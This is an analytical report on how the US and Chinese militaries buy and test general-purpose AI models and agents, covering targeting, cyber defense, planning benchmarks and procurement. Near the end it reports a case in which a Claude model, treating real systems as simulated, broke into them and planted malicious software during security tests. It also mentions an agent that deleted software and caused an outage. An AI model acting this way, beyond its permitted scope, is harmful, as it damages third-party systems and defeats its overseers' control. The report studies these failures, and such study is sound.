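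The choice of verb may explain part of the difference. An agent that someone made and never opened again counts as "built" but perhaps not as "deployed", and a release that counts every shared copy could reach a much higher number. Nobody has published definitions of these terms. Stanley also credited the 60,000 to an "Agent Factory", which may not cover everything users make for themselves.

How often people run the agents is a more useful number. The official cited by Breaking Defense counted 1.1 million sessions (one person using one agent once) by mid-April, or about 11 per agent. A popular agent can account for thousands of sessions, so a typical one must have had far fewer than 11. The official put the current rate at 180,000 sessions a week, somewhat below the average since launch, so people may have been trying agents and then dropping them. The platform had about 1.2 million users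 at the time, so that is about one agent session a week for every seven users.

A count of agents is therefore more like a count of spreadsheets than of staff. It shows that people were willing to try the tool and that it was easy to use, but not how many steps an agent takes alone or whether anyone depends on the result. Most of the examples would also count as services in Drexler's sense. The underlying model is the general part, and it lets a clerk and a budget analyst make quite different tools from the same product in an afternoon.

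### Agents on the Army's network

Army Cyber Command gives its agents more independence. In April 2026 it set up a small unit, Task Force Lexington, to develop agents for a few jobs in network operations, such as data engineer and exploitation analyst. By October it had "mapped out" a Cyber Protection Team made up of agents, as Lawrence reported in *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026). These teams normally consist of human specialists who look for intruders in military networks and help remove them.

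Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, who leads the command, described how the task force prepares an agent for use. It builds the agent for one role and trains it in a sandbox, a sealed copy of a network where mistakes do no harm. People watch what the agent does and retrain it. Over time they let it work on the Army's part of the real Pentagon network, where a human operator checks its work on each task before the two move on to the next. As the agents improve, Eubank said, "we open the framework up". He wants to loosen their limits step by step, drawing on what people have learned from running, defending and attacking networks.

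This is the clearest public case of a US military organization that wants agents to act with less supervision as they improve, rather than just to draft faster. It wants this because an intruder's software can move through a network in minutes, and a defending agent that waits for human approval at each step may lose. The Army is also buying in this area through Project Griffin, which is meant to build an "ecosystem" of defensive agents. The project drew more than 100 submissions from industry, and officials said in October that they had narrowed the field to two companies.

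Using agents on a network is also more dangerous than using them for office work, because an agent that can repair a network can damage it. Critics quoted by Breaking Defense pointed to an Amazon agent that reportedly tried to upgrade software by deleting it and starting again, which caused a 13-hour outage. Eubank said that none of the command's agents had "strayed to this point". His account is the only public one, and it covers only a few months of work by a task force that began with nearly a dozen people.

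Eubank did not name the model behind the agents. They probably run on general-purpose language models, since a dozen people could hardly have built separate software for so many roles in six months. There is better evidence that the National Security Agency has used a general-purpose model. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*, reported in June that parts of the agency had been able to use Anthropic's model until then. What the agency did with it is not public.

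### Planning and command

The January 2026 strategy in which Hegseth ordered "any lawful use" terms also set up seven "pace-setting projects", two of which involve agents. The Department of War (2026) describes Enterprise Agents as a playbook for putting agents into office work. Agent Network is meant to develop agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it and checking the result. The project's scope therefore covers nearly everything a headquarters does in wartime.

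Stanley gave a House subcommittee some details in May in his *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026). Indo-Pacific Command, which would direct a war with China, co-leads Agent Network. The CDAO also helps the command build an AI tool for decisions about supplies and risk. The office and European Command were developing an "Agentic Warfighting" initiative, which Stanley described as using AI for "enhanced decision-making and process automation". It would build on a version of the Maven Smart System that European Command already uses as its shared picture of operations.

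These projects are good evidence that senior leaders want agents in headquarters, and for more than paperwork, but weak evidence that the agents are in use. Hegseth required each project to hold a first demonstration within six months. Stanley told Congress who was working on Agent Network, but not what its agents could do or which model they ran on. Much the same information is missing for Thunderforge, the earlier planning project led by Scale AI.

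Michael gave a more concrete example of AI in planning. Once people had selected a target, a general model, or a system containing one, could work out when to strike it, given the weather and the positions of US and allied forces. The aim would be to use fewer resources and avoid hitting friendly units. A general model suits this work because it involves combining many kinds of information, but its output is a recommendation to an officer.

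In the strategy, Hegseth also ordered the CDAO to get the latest models to users within 30 days of their public release, and made this a main criterion for future purchases. In May, Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash to the public and to the Pentagon on the same day. Favoring the newest model makes sense for a buyer who expects general ability to keep rising and wants it everywhere. A buyer of software for one kind of missile would prefer a version that stays the same, because each change requires new tests. Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how reliably an AI system does what its users intend.

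### Targeting in the war with Iran

The Maven Smart System combines narrow and general AI, which are easy to confuse. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes both. The narrow part, which came first, uses computer-vision models trained to recognize particular objects. These models search drone and satellite imagery and put a yellow box around each possible target, and an analyst confirms or corrects the label. The user can then choose a target and see a ranked list of aircraft or other weapons that could strike it, with the time, distance and fuel each would need. The user orders the strike and watches the result in the same program.

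The general-purpose part is a language model that Palantir connects to the same data. Officers can question it in plain English, give it documents to work through, and build assistants with their own information and tools. Sean Batir, formerly Maven's chief technology officer at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said that language models help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop courses of action. They can also take in thousands of detections from the vision models and find patterns over time. An unnamed official at the agency credited language models with a fivefold increase in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold increase from computer vision.

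In early 2026 that language model was Claude. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) called it the only model then available on the military's classified systems, and reported that it was used in the raid that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. The war with Iran began on February 28, the day after Hegseth announced Anthropic's blacklisting, and the military kept using Claude. In the first 24 hours of the war, according to CSIS, Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets.

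Stanley's testimony contains the fullest official figures. He told Congress that Maven and a related data platform had enabled strikes on "upwards of 13,000 targets" within weeks. He said they had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds" and, elsewhere, that they had cut the time needed to synchronize targeting in the region "from weeks to hours". These figures may describe different stages of the work, but he didn't say so, which leaves it unclear how long a person had to think.

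A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds across the whole force. Many teams worked in parallel, and planners had probably chosen many of the targets before the war, so no single officer would have needed to decide that quickly. But Maven also reduces the number of people involved. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an Army corps with Maven used about 20 people to match the performance of the best targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000. Those 20 people can approve strikes as fast as the 2,000 did, but they cannot check them as thoroughly unless the software reliably does the checking for them.

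Officials dispute press accounts of what AI contributed. Fortune (2026) reported in March that AI was helping to identify potential targets quickly. Michael said in June that target lists were still made "independent of AI" and that AI helped with timing and resources. He may have meant the formal lists that specialists prepare in advance, not the vision models' detection of objects in live video. A broader claim would be hard to reconcile with the public demonstrations of Maven, in which a user selects a target that AI has detected.

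One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in the Iranian city of Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that US officials have variously blamed the strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision in such strikes and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played. The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26.

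More than one of these explanations could be true. If a database still listed the school as a military building, a vision model could have correctly marked a building, a language model could have accurately summarized the old record, and an officer with little time could have approved the strike. No public evidence shows that this happened, or that Claude handled the target. But the possibility makes "a human decides" and "the software worked" weaker assurances than they sound, because both could be true of a strike that nobody should have ordered.

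The Pentagon later removed Claude from its systems. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported in September that the change was nearly complete. 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, cites an October 5 BBC report that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products, later than planned because Claude was part of so many systems. The replacement took months but did not require a new Maven. Because the military can swap one company's general model for another's inside its main targeting system, it is buying a general ability and treating the individual model as a replaceable part.

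### Drones and the Autonomous Warfare Command

The military's interest in AI looks most like an interest in narrow weapons in its work on drones. Swarm Forge, another of the seven projects in Hegseth's strategy, pairs combat units with technology companies to find and test new ways of fighting with AI. Stanley described it to Congress as a "semi-autonomous swarm development program" and did not name any model. The best-documented use of a general-purpose model with drones is the contest entry that Toh and Ayoub describe, in which an OpenAI model would translate a commander's spoken orders.

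On September 30, 2026, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, a headquarters led by a four-star officer that would bring together the military's scattered drone programs. Vincent (2026) obtained a November 30 memo with the schedule and reported it in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The Pentagon is to send the president its choice of commander by January 7 and have the command operating by October 1, 2027. The new command needs authorization from Congress, but according to the memo, the defense secretary could delegate existing powers if Congress does not pass legislation.

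The approved mission is to build and sustain "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and to win the "cost exchange", which means destroying expensive equipment with cheap equipment. This requires factories, spare parts and software that can steer a drone when the enemy jams its radio link. It doesn't require a general-purpose model, which would be too large to run on most drones. Such models could still be useful at headquarters, where staff have to plan for thousands of drones at once. Stanley spoke of using large amounts of computing power to study combat footage, identify enemy equipment and coordinate swarms, though narrow models could also do this work.

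The five groups differ less in whether people use general models than in how much the software may do before somebody approves it.

| Use | Model | General or narrow | What it does without approval | Who says so |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | Gemini, ChatGPT, Grok | General models, mostly set to narrow jobs | Collects material and drafts; a person is supposed to review | Pentagon officials, in Breaking Defense and DefenseScoop |
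| Cyber defense | Undisclosed | Separate roles, probably on general models | Carries out a task on the Army's network, then a person checks it | Lt. Gen. Eubank, in Lawrence |
| Planning and command | Undisclosed for Agent Network | Broad by design | Undisclosed | Hegseth's strategy; Stanley |
| Targeting | Vision models; Claude until about October 2026 | Both | Detects, labels and ranks; a person orders the strike | CSIS |
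| Drones | Undisclosed for Swarm Forge | Mostly narrow, as far as is known | Undisclosed; officially "semi-autonomous" | Stanley |

### What the budgets can show

Judged by money alone, general-purpose AI looks like a sideline for the military compared with autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal 2027 includes $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, its main organization for autonomous weapons, according to The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*. The four contracts with frontier developers have a combined ceiling of $800 million, about 1.5% of that, and the Pentagon committed only $8 million when it signed them.

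The figures measure different things, however. The $54.6 billion is a request for a single year, which Congress may cut, while the $800 million is a ceiling spread over the life of four contracts. The Next Web compares the request with $13.4 billion the year before, but that earlier sum was for AI and autonomy in general, so the apparent fourfold growth does not compare like with like. A drone budget also covers hardware, including motors, batteries and often warheads, and many drones fly only once. A developer that has already trained a model for the public can let another million people use it for little more than the cost of the computing, so the price of a copy is a very poor measure of how much the buyer wants it.

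Much of the Pentagon's spending on general models also falls outside these contracts. Its later agreements for classified networks have no published prices, and some payments go through Palantir and the cloud companies. The largest item is computing, for which the Pentagon asked for close to $30 billion in fiscal 2027 under the AI Arsenal, a plan for supercomputers and data centers. According to Stanley, the biggest of these centers would train large general models on classified data, and smaller ones would adapt models to particular regions. Some of the capacity will run simulations or analyze drone video, so the $30 billion is not a budget for agents, but it is much closer than $800 million to the cost of general-purpose AI. Another $2.3 billion request covers Maven and a companion system for coordinating fire, which use both kinds of AI.

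The comparison shows that general models have not replaced narrow weapons in the Pentagon's plans. It cannot be used to rank the two, because the military appears to want both and only the weapons are physical hardware.

### The case that the demand is narrower

One could still doubt that the military is a customer for general agents, because most of the use that officials describe is clerical. Michael said of GenAI.mil that "we're not talking about the warfighters in Central Command", only about the average employee. The military must send Congress 1,400 reports a year, so it would buy a good drafting tool even if it didn't want a machine that pursues goals by itself. Glassman added that the department employs a lot of mechanics, who may have little use for a drafting tool or an agent.

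Stanley supplied the best evidence on this side in September. "AI is getting put into everything," he said. "That scares me, mainly because of capacity." An agent that takes 50 steps uses far more computing power than a chatbot that gives one reply. He wanted the department to choose models more deliberately, so that each was "fit for purpose" and the right size for its job. If the largest general models cost too much to run for three million people, many tasks will go to smaller models and some to software that can do only one task, which is close to what Drexler expected.

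Stanley was talking about cost, though, and the Pentagon is asking for nearly $30 billion to relieve the shortage he described. Smaller models can also be general. Gemini 3.5 Flash, which the Pentagon adopted on the day it was released, is one of Google's cheaper, faster models, and it can still draft, translate and write code. According to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026), Stanley said the same month that the department was extending Maven to logistics, unit readiness, supply chains and budgets, and that it had already replaced "six, eight, ten" separate systems. Merging these tools into one platform with general models inside it suggests that officials don't expect narrow tools to be enough.

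On the evidence so far, the US military clearly buys general-purpose models for use in offices and in war. It also buys agents, but mostly ones that do a short task and hand the result to a person. Demand for agents that act alone for longer is well documented only in cyber defense, where waiting for approval does the most harm. Agent Network would extend that demand to directing battles if it does what Hegseth's strategy describes.

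### How far to trust the official figures

Nearly all of these numbers come from people with a reason to make them large. Hegseth's strategy requires the CDAO to measure how much people use AI systems and makes those measurements the main basis for funding projects, so an official who reports a project's user numbers is also arguing for its budget. Staff have a similar incentive, and an employee who opens the tool once because the boss asked about it counts as a user. Glassman described staff as "pressurized to use it" and said that leaders were "cattle-driving" everything into GenAI.mil.

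Stanley said that Maven "enabled" 13,000 strikes in the war, but that number also depends on how many aircraft and missiles the United States sent, and he did not estimate how many strikes there would have been without the software. He also did not say how many strikes hit their intended targets. The system's owners chose to count speed and volume. Independent reviewers would also want to know how often analysts rejected a label or a recommendation, because a very low rate could mean either excellent software or inattentive analysts.

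Most known use is clerical, but that partly reflects which uses the Pentagon is willing to disclose. The counts of users, agents and sessions come from an unclassified platform, where most of the work is bound to be office work. The Pentagon publishes no counts for the secret and top-secret networks, where officers plan operations and choose targets. When it announced its agreements with eight companies for those networks in May, it did not answer a question from DefenseScoop (2026) about whether all of them had permission to operate there yet.

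## Tests of general-purpose models on military tasks

The Pentagon has published no error rates for GenAI.mil, so the best public evidence of how well general-purpose models do military work comes from experiments. The Air Force has timed planning software against its own staff, and outside researchers have had general models analyze staff papers, choose targets and manage nuclear crises. The most favorable results come from software that companies built for a single purpose.

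### Planning software against Air Force staff

The Air Force ran three trials in 2025 under the name DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In the first two, developers had at most two weeks to build tools for battle managers, the staff who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. The tools proposed courses of action, such as which aircraft should strike a target, by what route and with what support.

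| Trial | Task | With the software | Staff alone | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1 | Respond to battle problems, from strikes to refueling | Three times as many valid solutions | Baseline | About the same for both, according to Breaking Defense |
| DASH 2 | Choose a weapon for each target | 10 options in about 8 seconds | 3 options in about 16 minutes | Officials differed |
| DASH 3 | Plan across air, sea, space and cyber | Options in under a minute | About 19 minutes | 97% of the best tool's options were viable, and 48% of the staff's |

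*Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, Henley's official account of DASH 2, reported that the software was about as accurate as people. It also mentioned a tool whose recommendations were valid only 70% of the time, though a single adjustment would have raised that above 90%. A few days later, Maj. Gen. Robert Claude, who worked on the project, told reporters that not all the AI's plans were viable, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reported his example, a plan that used an infrared-guided weapon in cloudy weather.

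Small errors like this matter more as the number of options grows. Two companies in DASH 2 each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. At ten seconds each, an officer would need 50 minutes to check the options for one problem, about three times as long as the staff took to plan by hand. The extra options are useful only if the software ranks them well or if people stop checking most of them.

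In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026), Col. John Ohlund, who directed DASH 3, gave several reasons for caution about the software's apparently clear win. The organizers had deliberately put the staff under stress and given them unfamiliar problems, such as protecting a drifting Navy ship. One participant was an airman with two years of training. The company behind the best tool had also cleaned up the briefing data so that its software could read it. None of the tools was ready for operational use. According to Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the simulation also did not fully include weather. People running the exercise announced events such as airfield closures by hand, so the 97% does not show that developers had fixed the kind of mistake the general described.

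Every tool in these trials was built for one step of battle management. Some may have contained a general language model, since Ohlund warned about hallucinations from language models that do not know military jargon, but the Air Force did not name the companies. A follow-up trial in May 2026 linked three such tools from different companies, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*. One captain said the team could finish five or six tasks in the time it had previously needed for one. This design is close to Drexler's collection of bounded services. The best public evidence that AI can outperform military planners therefore supports buying narrow tools at least as strongly as buying general agents.

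### General models on staff work

*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tests general models more directly. It uses mission analysis, the planning stage in which a staff reads everything about a crisis and states the problem before anyone proposes a solution. Planning experts invented ten crises, each with ten to twelve documents that were partly incomplete or contradictory. For each crisis, they also wrote a checklist of points a good brief should make and mistakes it should avoid, with 1,257 items across all ten. Twenty models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, wrote at least three briefs per crisis, and another model graded more than a thousand of them.

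The best model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, got 62% of the items right. On a second score, which weights items by importance and subtracts for mistakes, it reached 0.57 out of 1. Across the models, the success rate was 58% on points that a single document stated outright and 33% on points they had to infer. In one test crisis, for example, US forces are protecting Cuban civilians while their staff prepares plans for regime change. A good brief would include the tension between the two and a warning to commanders to keep them apart. The models were especially weak at anticipating what a commander would need to know or decide next.

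Each brief contained about four of the listed mistakes, but omissions accounted for six in ten of the missed points. That is a problem for a military that relies on people to review drafts, because noticing an omission, unlike spotting a false sentence, requires having already done much of the analysis.

The study's main weakness is that no human staff wrote briefs for comparison, so 62% could be better or worse than a real headquarters would score. The experts also often disagreed about whether a brief had met a requirement. Agreement among four planners who graded a sample was 0.42, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The models also worked from a single prompt, without the tools and repeated attempts available to an agent.

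Dividing the work among agents may help. *IFPV* (2026) describes a system in which four kinds of agent find routes, analyze, plan and check the result. In simulations it raised mission success by 19.4% over a language model that planned in one step. Because that baseline was also software, the result does not show how the system compares with officers.

Most of MA-Bench's named authors work for Scale AI, which leads the Thunderforge planning project. The company's advertising makes much more confident claims than its researchers do. Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster* promises "reliable AI agents" and cites results from Thunderforge. The advertisement does not explain how the company measured the 36%, and time saved is a poor guide to what the plans leave out.

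In an unusual failure on MA-Bench, a content filter cut off Claude Fable 5.1 mid-sentence on every brief for one crisis and on four of five for another. Without those nine briefs, the model scored about the same as Claude Opus 5. A military buyer who saw this would probably ask for a looser filter before looking for a different kind of software. The Pentagon's own version of Claude already had monitoring software that could not interrupt the model, so this failure may be limited to the commercial product.

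### Civilian targets and the law of war

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) examined what models choose when some of their options are unlawful. It used 90 simulated air conflicts, 30 each with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. In each, one model ran all six invented countries and chose up to three actions a turn for 14 turns. The 30 available actions included strikes on civilian sites such as a hospital and a refugee camp. Llama selected at least one strike on a civilian site in about two-thirds of its simulations, GPT-4o in about a third and Gemini in about a sixth.

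Drinkall also used past attacks to estimate the casualties from each kind of strike on a civilian or dual-use site, such as a bridge or power station. The average for the strikes that models chose rose from 16.5 estimated casualties in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five, and a shorter test would have made all three models look safer.

The rates are per simulation, however, and a simulation could include as many as 252 choices. Llama averaged 3.47 strikes on civilian targets, about 1.4% of that maximum, and Gemini averaged 0.9, about 0.4%. Even the lower rate would be unacceptable in a system that acted alone, though an officer who reviewed each strike ought to catch a proposal to bomb a refugee camp. The study's main weakness is its list of options, half of which were strikes. Drinkall acknowledges that this may have encouraged aggression, and no human officers chose from the same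 list for comparison. All three models are also far behind the ones the Pentagon now uses.

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios from wars since 1945, with countries and places made anonymous. Small models violated the law of war at rates of nearly 70%, while the leading closed models mostly complied. Performance fell sharply when the researchers compressed models to fit on field hardware or withheld much of the information. Models committed fewer violations when they reasoned explicitly before answering.

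The difference between large and small models matters because drones and handheld devices cannot run the largest ones. A military that tests a model on a server learns little about the smaller version it puts in the field. WARBENCH's weakness is that it builds its legal scenarios around recognized dilemmas, such as human shields, while a real staff may first have to notice the dilemma in a stream of ordinary reports.

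### Simulated nuclear crises

In 2024, Rivera and colleagues found that several language models tended to escalate simplified conflicts. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues found that models were more aggressive than national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) summarizes both studies and uses newer models and much longer games.

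GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match it. The 30 options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a model's choice with a more violent one, to represent an accident or an unauthorized act.

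Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because a simulated accident pushed an already extreme choice to the maximum. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing.

The effect of deadlines should worry a buyer more than these totals. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a time limit and in every game with one. Its win rate against the other models rose from zero to 75% when there was a time limit. An evaluator who had run only the games without one would have approved GPT-5.2 as a cautious, rather passive adviser, without knowing how it behaved under a deadline.

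The nuclear-use rates are weak evidence of what a model would recommend in a real crisis. There were few games and no human players. As Payne notes, the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so other details of those scenarios may explain part of the change. The models also played heads of state, whereas in the US military's known uses they do at most the work of a staff officer.

### Security tests that reached real systems

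A model may behave differently if it treats a situation as simulated. In September 2026, Anthropic analyzed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models' instructions said that they had no internet access, but a setup error had left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 put malicious software in a public repository. Its written reasoning repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated, despite considerable evidence that they were real. When researchers reran parts of the episode with clearer signs that the surroundings were real, the model stopped taking harmful actions only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic attributed the behavior to biased reasoning and recklessness, and found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task. A search of about 481 million records found no other cases as severe, so such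 behavior seems rare, but the company's tests before release had not revealed this risk. In a simulated replay, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

Anthropic considers this behavior unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack. That is less reassuring for the Pentagon, because its terms for Claude allowed offensive cyber operations, in which an agent has to know which systems it may attack. The tests also ran without the safeguards in Anthropic's commercial products, but a military might want those safeguards loosened for such operations.

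### Vetting before and after the 2025 awards

The Pentagon has said little about how it tested general-purpose models before buying them. Soon after the 2025 awards, DefenseScoop asked the CDAO what it had done to establish that the four developers' models were trustworthy enough for military use. An official replied that the department would assess the models' "opportunities and risks" as part of the prototype work. The official also mentioned "risk management practices" and compliance with security policies, but described no tests that the models had passed beforehand and declined to elaborate.

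Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, thought the office had missed an easy chance to say that it would work with the companies on testing. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute argued that proper evaluation usually takes much longer than these awards had allowed, and pointed out that the Pentagon had recently halved its operational testing office. Anthropic told DefenseScoop that it carried out "rigorous safety testing", but gave no details of tests with or for the Pentagon. It also said it did not share its model weights. Shanahan had said that the government could do much more with the weights than with access to the model alone.

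It can be reasonable to test a model during the prototype stage, because nobody can fully test it for a use that the contract has not yet named. But some check then has to keep unsuitable prototypes from going into operation. In June 2026 the White House rescinded the 2024 testing rules and ordered new ones. Hegseth's 30-day deadline for getting new models to users is long enough to run an existing benchmark, but probably too short to find an unfamiliar flaw like the one in Mythos 5 that its developer missed.

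### Test results and buying decisions

Simulations can show that a model can fail in a certain way, and they can compare models fairly on the same task. They are much worse at predicting how often a model will fail in service, because a detail as small as a deadline in the prompt can completely change the result. The most useful missing experiment would give the same problems to a human staff and several general models, and have officers grade the plans without knowing who or what wrote them. The Air Force compared people with purpose-built software, and MA-Bench tested general models without a human staff for comparison.

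Poor results have not visibly slowed buying. The Air Force began DASH 3 within about two months of the flawed plans in DASH 2, and in May 2026 it was still asking industry for more such tools, according to a notice reproduced by FedOps (2026). Henley reports in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that, after the next trial, officers described a route from these experiments to classified networks. Losey (2026) reports in *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* that a top Air Force official said on November 30 that AI would transform the military's wargames. The Pentagon announced its agreements with eight companies for classified networks less than three months after Payne published the nuclear simulations. It has dropped one frontier developer, Anthropic, over contract terms.

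Buyers have some reason to keep buying. The escalation studies test models in a role that the Pentagon has not publicly assigned to them, and the models keep improving. Commanders will also compare the software with human staff, who produced viable plans less than half the time in DASH 3.

The people who have to use the agents may be harder to persuade. In *Will airmen trust AI?*, Tucker (2026) reported in September that Air Force leaders and operators would need new doctrine, training and permissions to become comfortable with agents. The War Zone reported that in DARPA tests several years ago, at least one fighter pilot switched off an AI assistant before it could help with the flight, convinced that it was dangerous.

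## Purchases by other countries' militaries

Militaries outside the United States also buy general-purpose models. China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) asks for several of them by name. The French armed forces have a contract with the developer Mistral, NATO has bought a version of Maven, and Israel's military has used American models through cloud services. The Chinese purchases matter most for a restriction on agents, because the US government would be reluctant to give up agents if it believed the PLA was keeping them. There is plenty of evidence for these purchases, but it is mostly documents about what the PLA wanted to buy.

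### What the PLA asks for

The largest study is *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It draws on more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The researchers translated the requests with a language model and then read a large subset themselves. Much of the AI described in the requests is narrow, such as software to find ships in satellite images or pick out submarines from sonar data.

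Some requests were for general models. One was for "large foundation models" that would work together on video, images, speech, text and code from news and government sources. Another was for a language model to collect information from across the internet on the targets of influence campaigns. A third was for a language model to monitor network data for early signs of an epidemic.

Probasco and colleagues did not count the requests by technique or task, because many contained too little detail and others combined several techniques. Their study therefore does not show what share of the requests were for general models or agents. The study probably understates current interest, because the period it covered ended just before January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek became famous for a cheap and capable model that anyone could download.

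Later searches were for models by name. A Reuters investigation, carried by TechCentral in October 2025, found a dozen PLA tenders from that year that pointed to the use of DeepSeek and one that mentioned Alibaba's model Qwen. It also found two dozen tenders and patents concerning drones that could recognize and track targets or fly in formation. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025), a study for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, found "dozens" of procurement documents in six months that called for tools based on DeepSeek. That is very few, since the PLA posts about 25,000 notices a day on its purchasing site, but a search by name misses tenders for a language model in which no model is named.

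The tasks are more informative than the totals. McFaul and Bresnick quote several tenders from 2025 in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. The Indian news agency IANS describes others, taken from a November 2026 congressional report, in *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026).

| Date | Models named | What the PLA wanted | Described by |
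|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Zhipu's GLM | Models to adapt for use on a military office network | IANS |
| March 2025 | DeepSeek and others | A cyber range (a training network for hacking and defense) | McFaul and Bresnick |
| August 2025 | DeepSeek | Translation, information extraction, question answering, document drafting, flight-path analysis and image comparison | McFaul and Bresnick |
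| January 2026 | Qwen and DeepSeek | Servers for an "intelligent command information system" | IANS |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax | Models to develop software and AI agents without internet access | IANS |
| July 2026 | DeepSeek or Qwen | Help with medical records and clinical decisions | IANS |

The August 2025 request is good evidence of demand for a general capability, because one military unit wanted a single system to do six quite different jobs. Separate image software may handle part of the work, but a buyer who wanted only to compare photographs would not base the system on a language model. McFaul and Bresnick also found requests to use DeepSeek in propaganda and "psychological attack" systems and in a system for commanding groups of unmanned vehicles. The vehicle system resembles the American drone contest, where a general model has a narrow job inside a weapon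 system.

Only the May 2026 document in the table mentions agents. It was a request for comments, so the PLA may still have been working out what to order. The evidence that Chinese units want general models is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they want agents to act with little supervision.

### From a tender to a working system

A tender invites companies to bid, but the PLA may receive no suitable bid, the winner may deliver something that doesn't work, or the unit that ordered it may stop using it after a month. Probasco and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell from the requests which proposals led to systems the PLA adopted. Most budgets were small and many deadlines were three to six months away, which suggests that units were experimenting.

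Contract awards are somewhat better evidence than requests. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* collected 2,857 notices of AI-related awards from the same two years. That is less than a third as many as the requests, but this does not mean the other requests failed, because some awards may be secret and one may answer several requests. An award also does not prove that anyone delivered a working product.

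A count of tenders can include the same project twice. In the March 2025 notice for a cyber range, a unit in Anhui Province asked for "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". IANS describes a notice dated July 10 that also specifies DeepSeek for a cyber range and uses both phrases, so the PLA may have put one project out to tender twice. The congressional committees that cited the July notice did not identify any live operation in which the military had used DeepSeek.

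There are a few signs of actual use. In February 2025 the state-owned arms maker Norinco unveiled a military vehicle that could carry out support tasks by itself at 50 kilometers per hour and that, according to Reuters, was powered by DeepSeek. A senior engineer who had worked on the J-15 and J-35 fighters said his team was using DeepSeek in its research, Cheung and Lau report. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University wrote that their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, compared with 48 hours for human planners. Reuters could not verify this claim, which, like some of the US Air Force's results, covers the speed of the assessments but not their quality.

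Chinese military researchers have also criticized the models. According to Cheung and Lau, experts at the Army Artillery and Air Defense Academy found DeepSeek's R1 too large for small drones, while a smaller version sometimes assigned targets too aggressively. Others worried about data leaks and decisions that nobody could explain afterwards. Cheung and Lau called adoption "nascent" in October 2025. Judging by the 2026 tenders, the PLA remained interested despite these doubts.

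Some of this research also has a policy purpose. McFaul and Bresnick published their article before a House committee discussed export controls, and argued that access to American chips helps the PLA. They wrote that the PLA was "actively adopting" commercial language models, but acknowledged that procurement documents could not support comprehensive claims about adoption. The 2023 and 2024 requests are hard for outsiders to check because the originals are no longer online and Probasco and colleagues do not cite them individually. Still, CSET, Jamestown, Reuters and the congressional committees all describe tenders that name these models, so the basic finding that demand exists does not depend on one group's reading.

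### Models that anyone can download

A Chinese military unit can use DeepSeek's models without buying them from the company. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission on China, notes that most Chinese laboratories publish their models' weights. A contractor can copy the weights to a closed military network and run the model there, and the developer may never find out.

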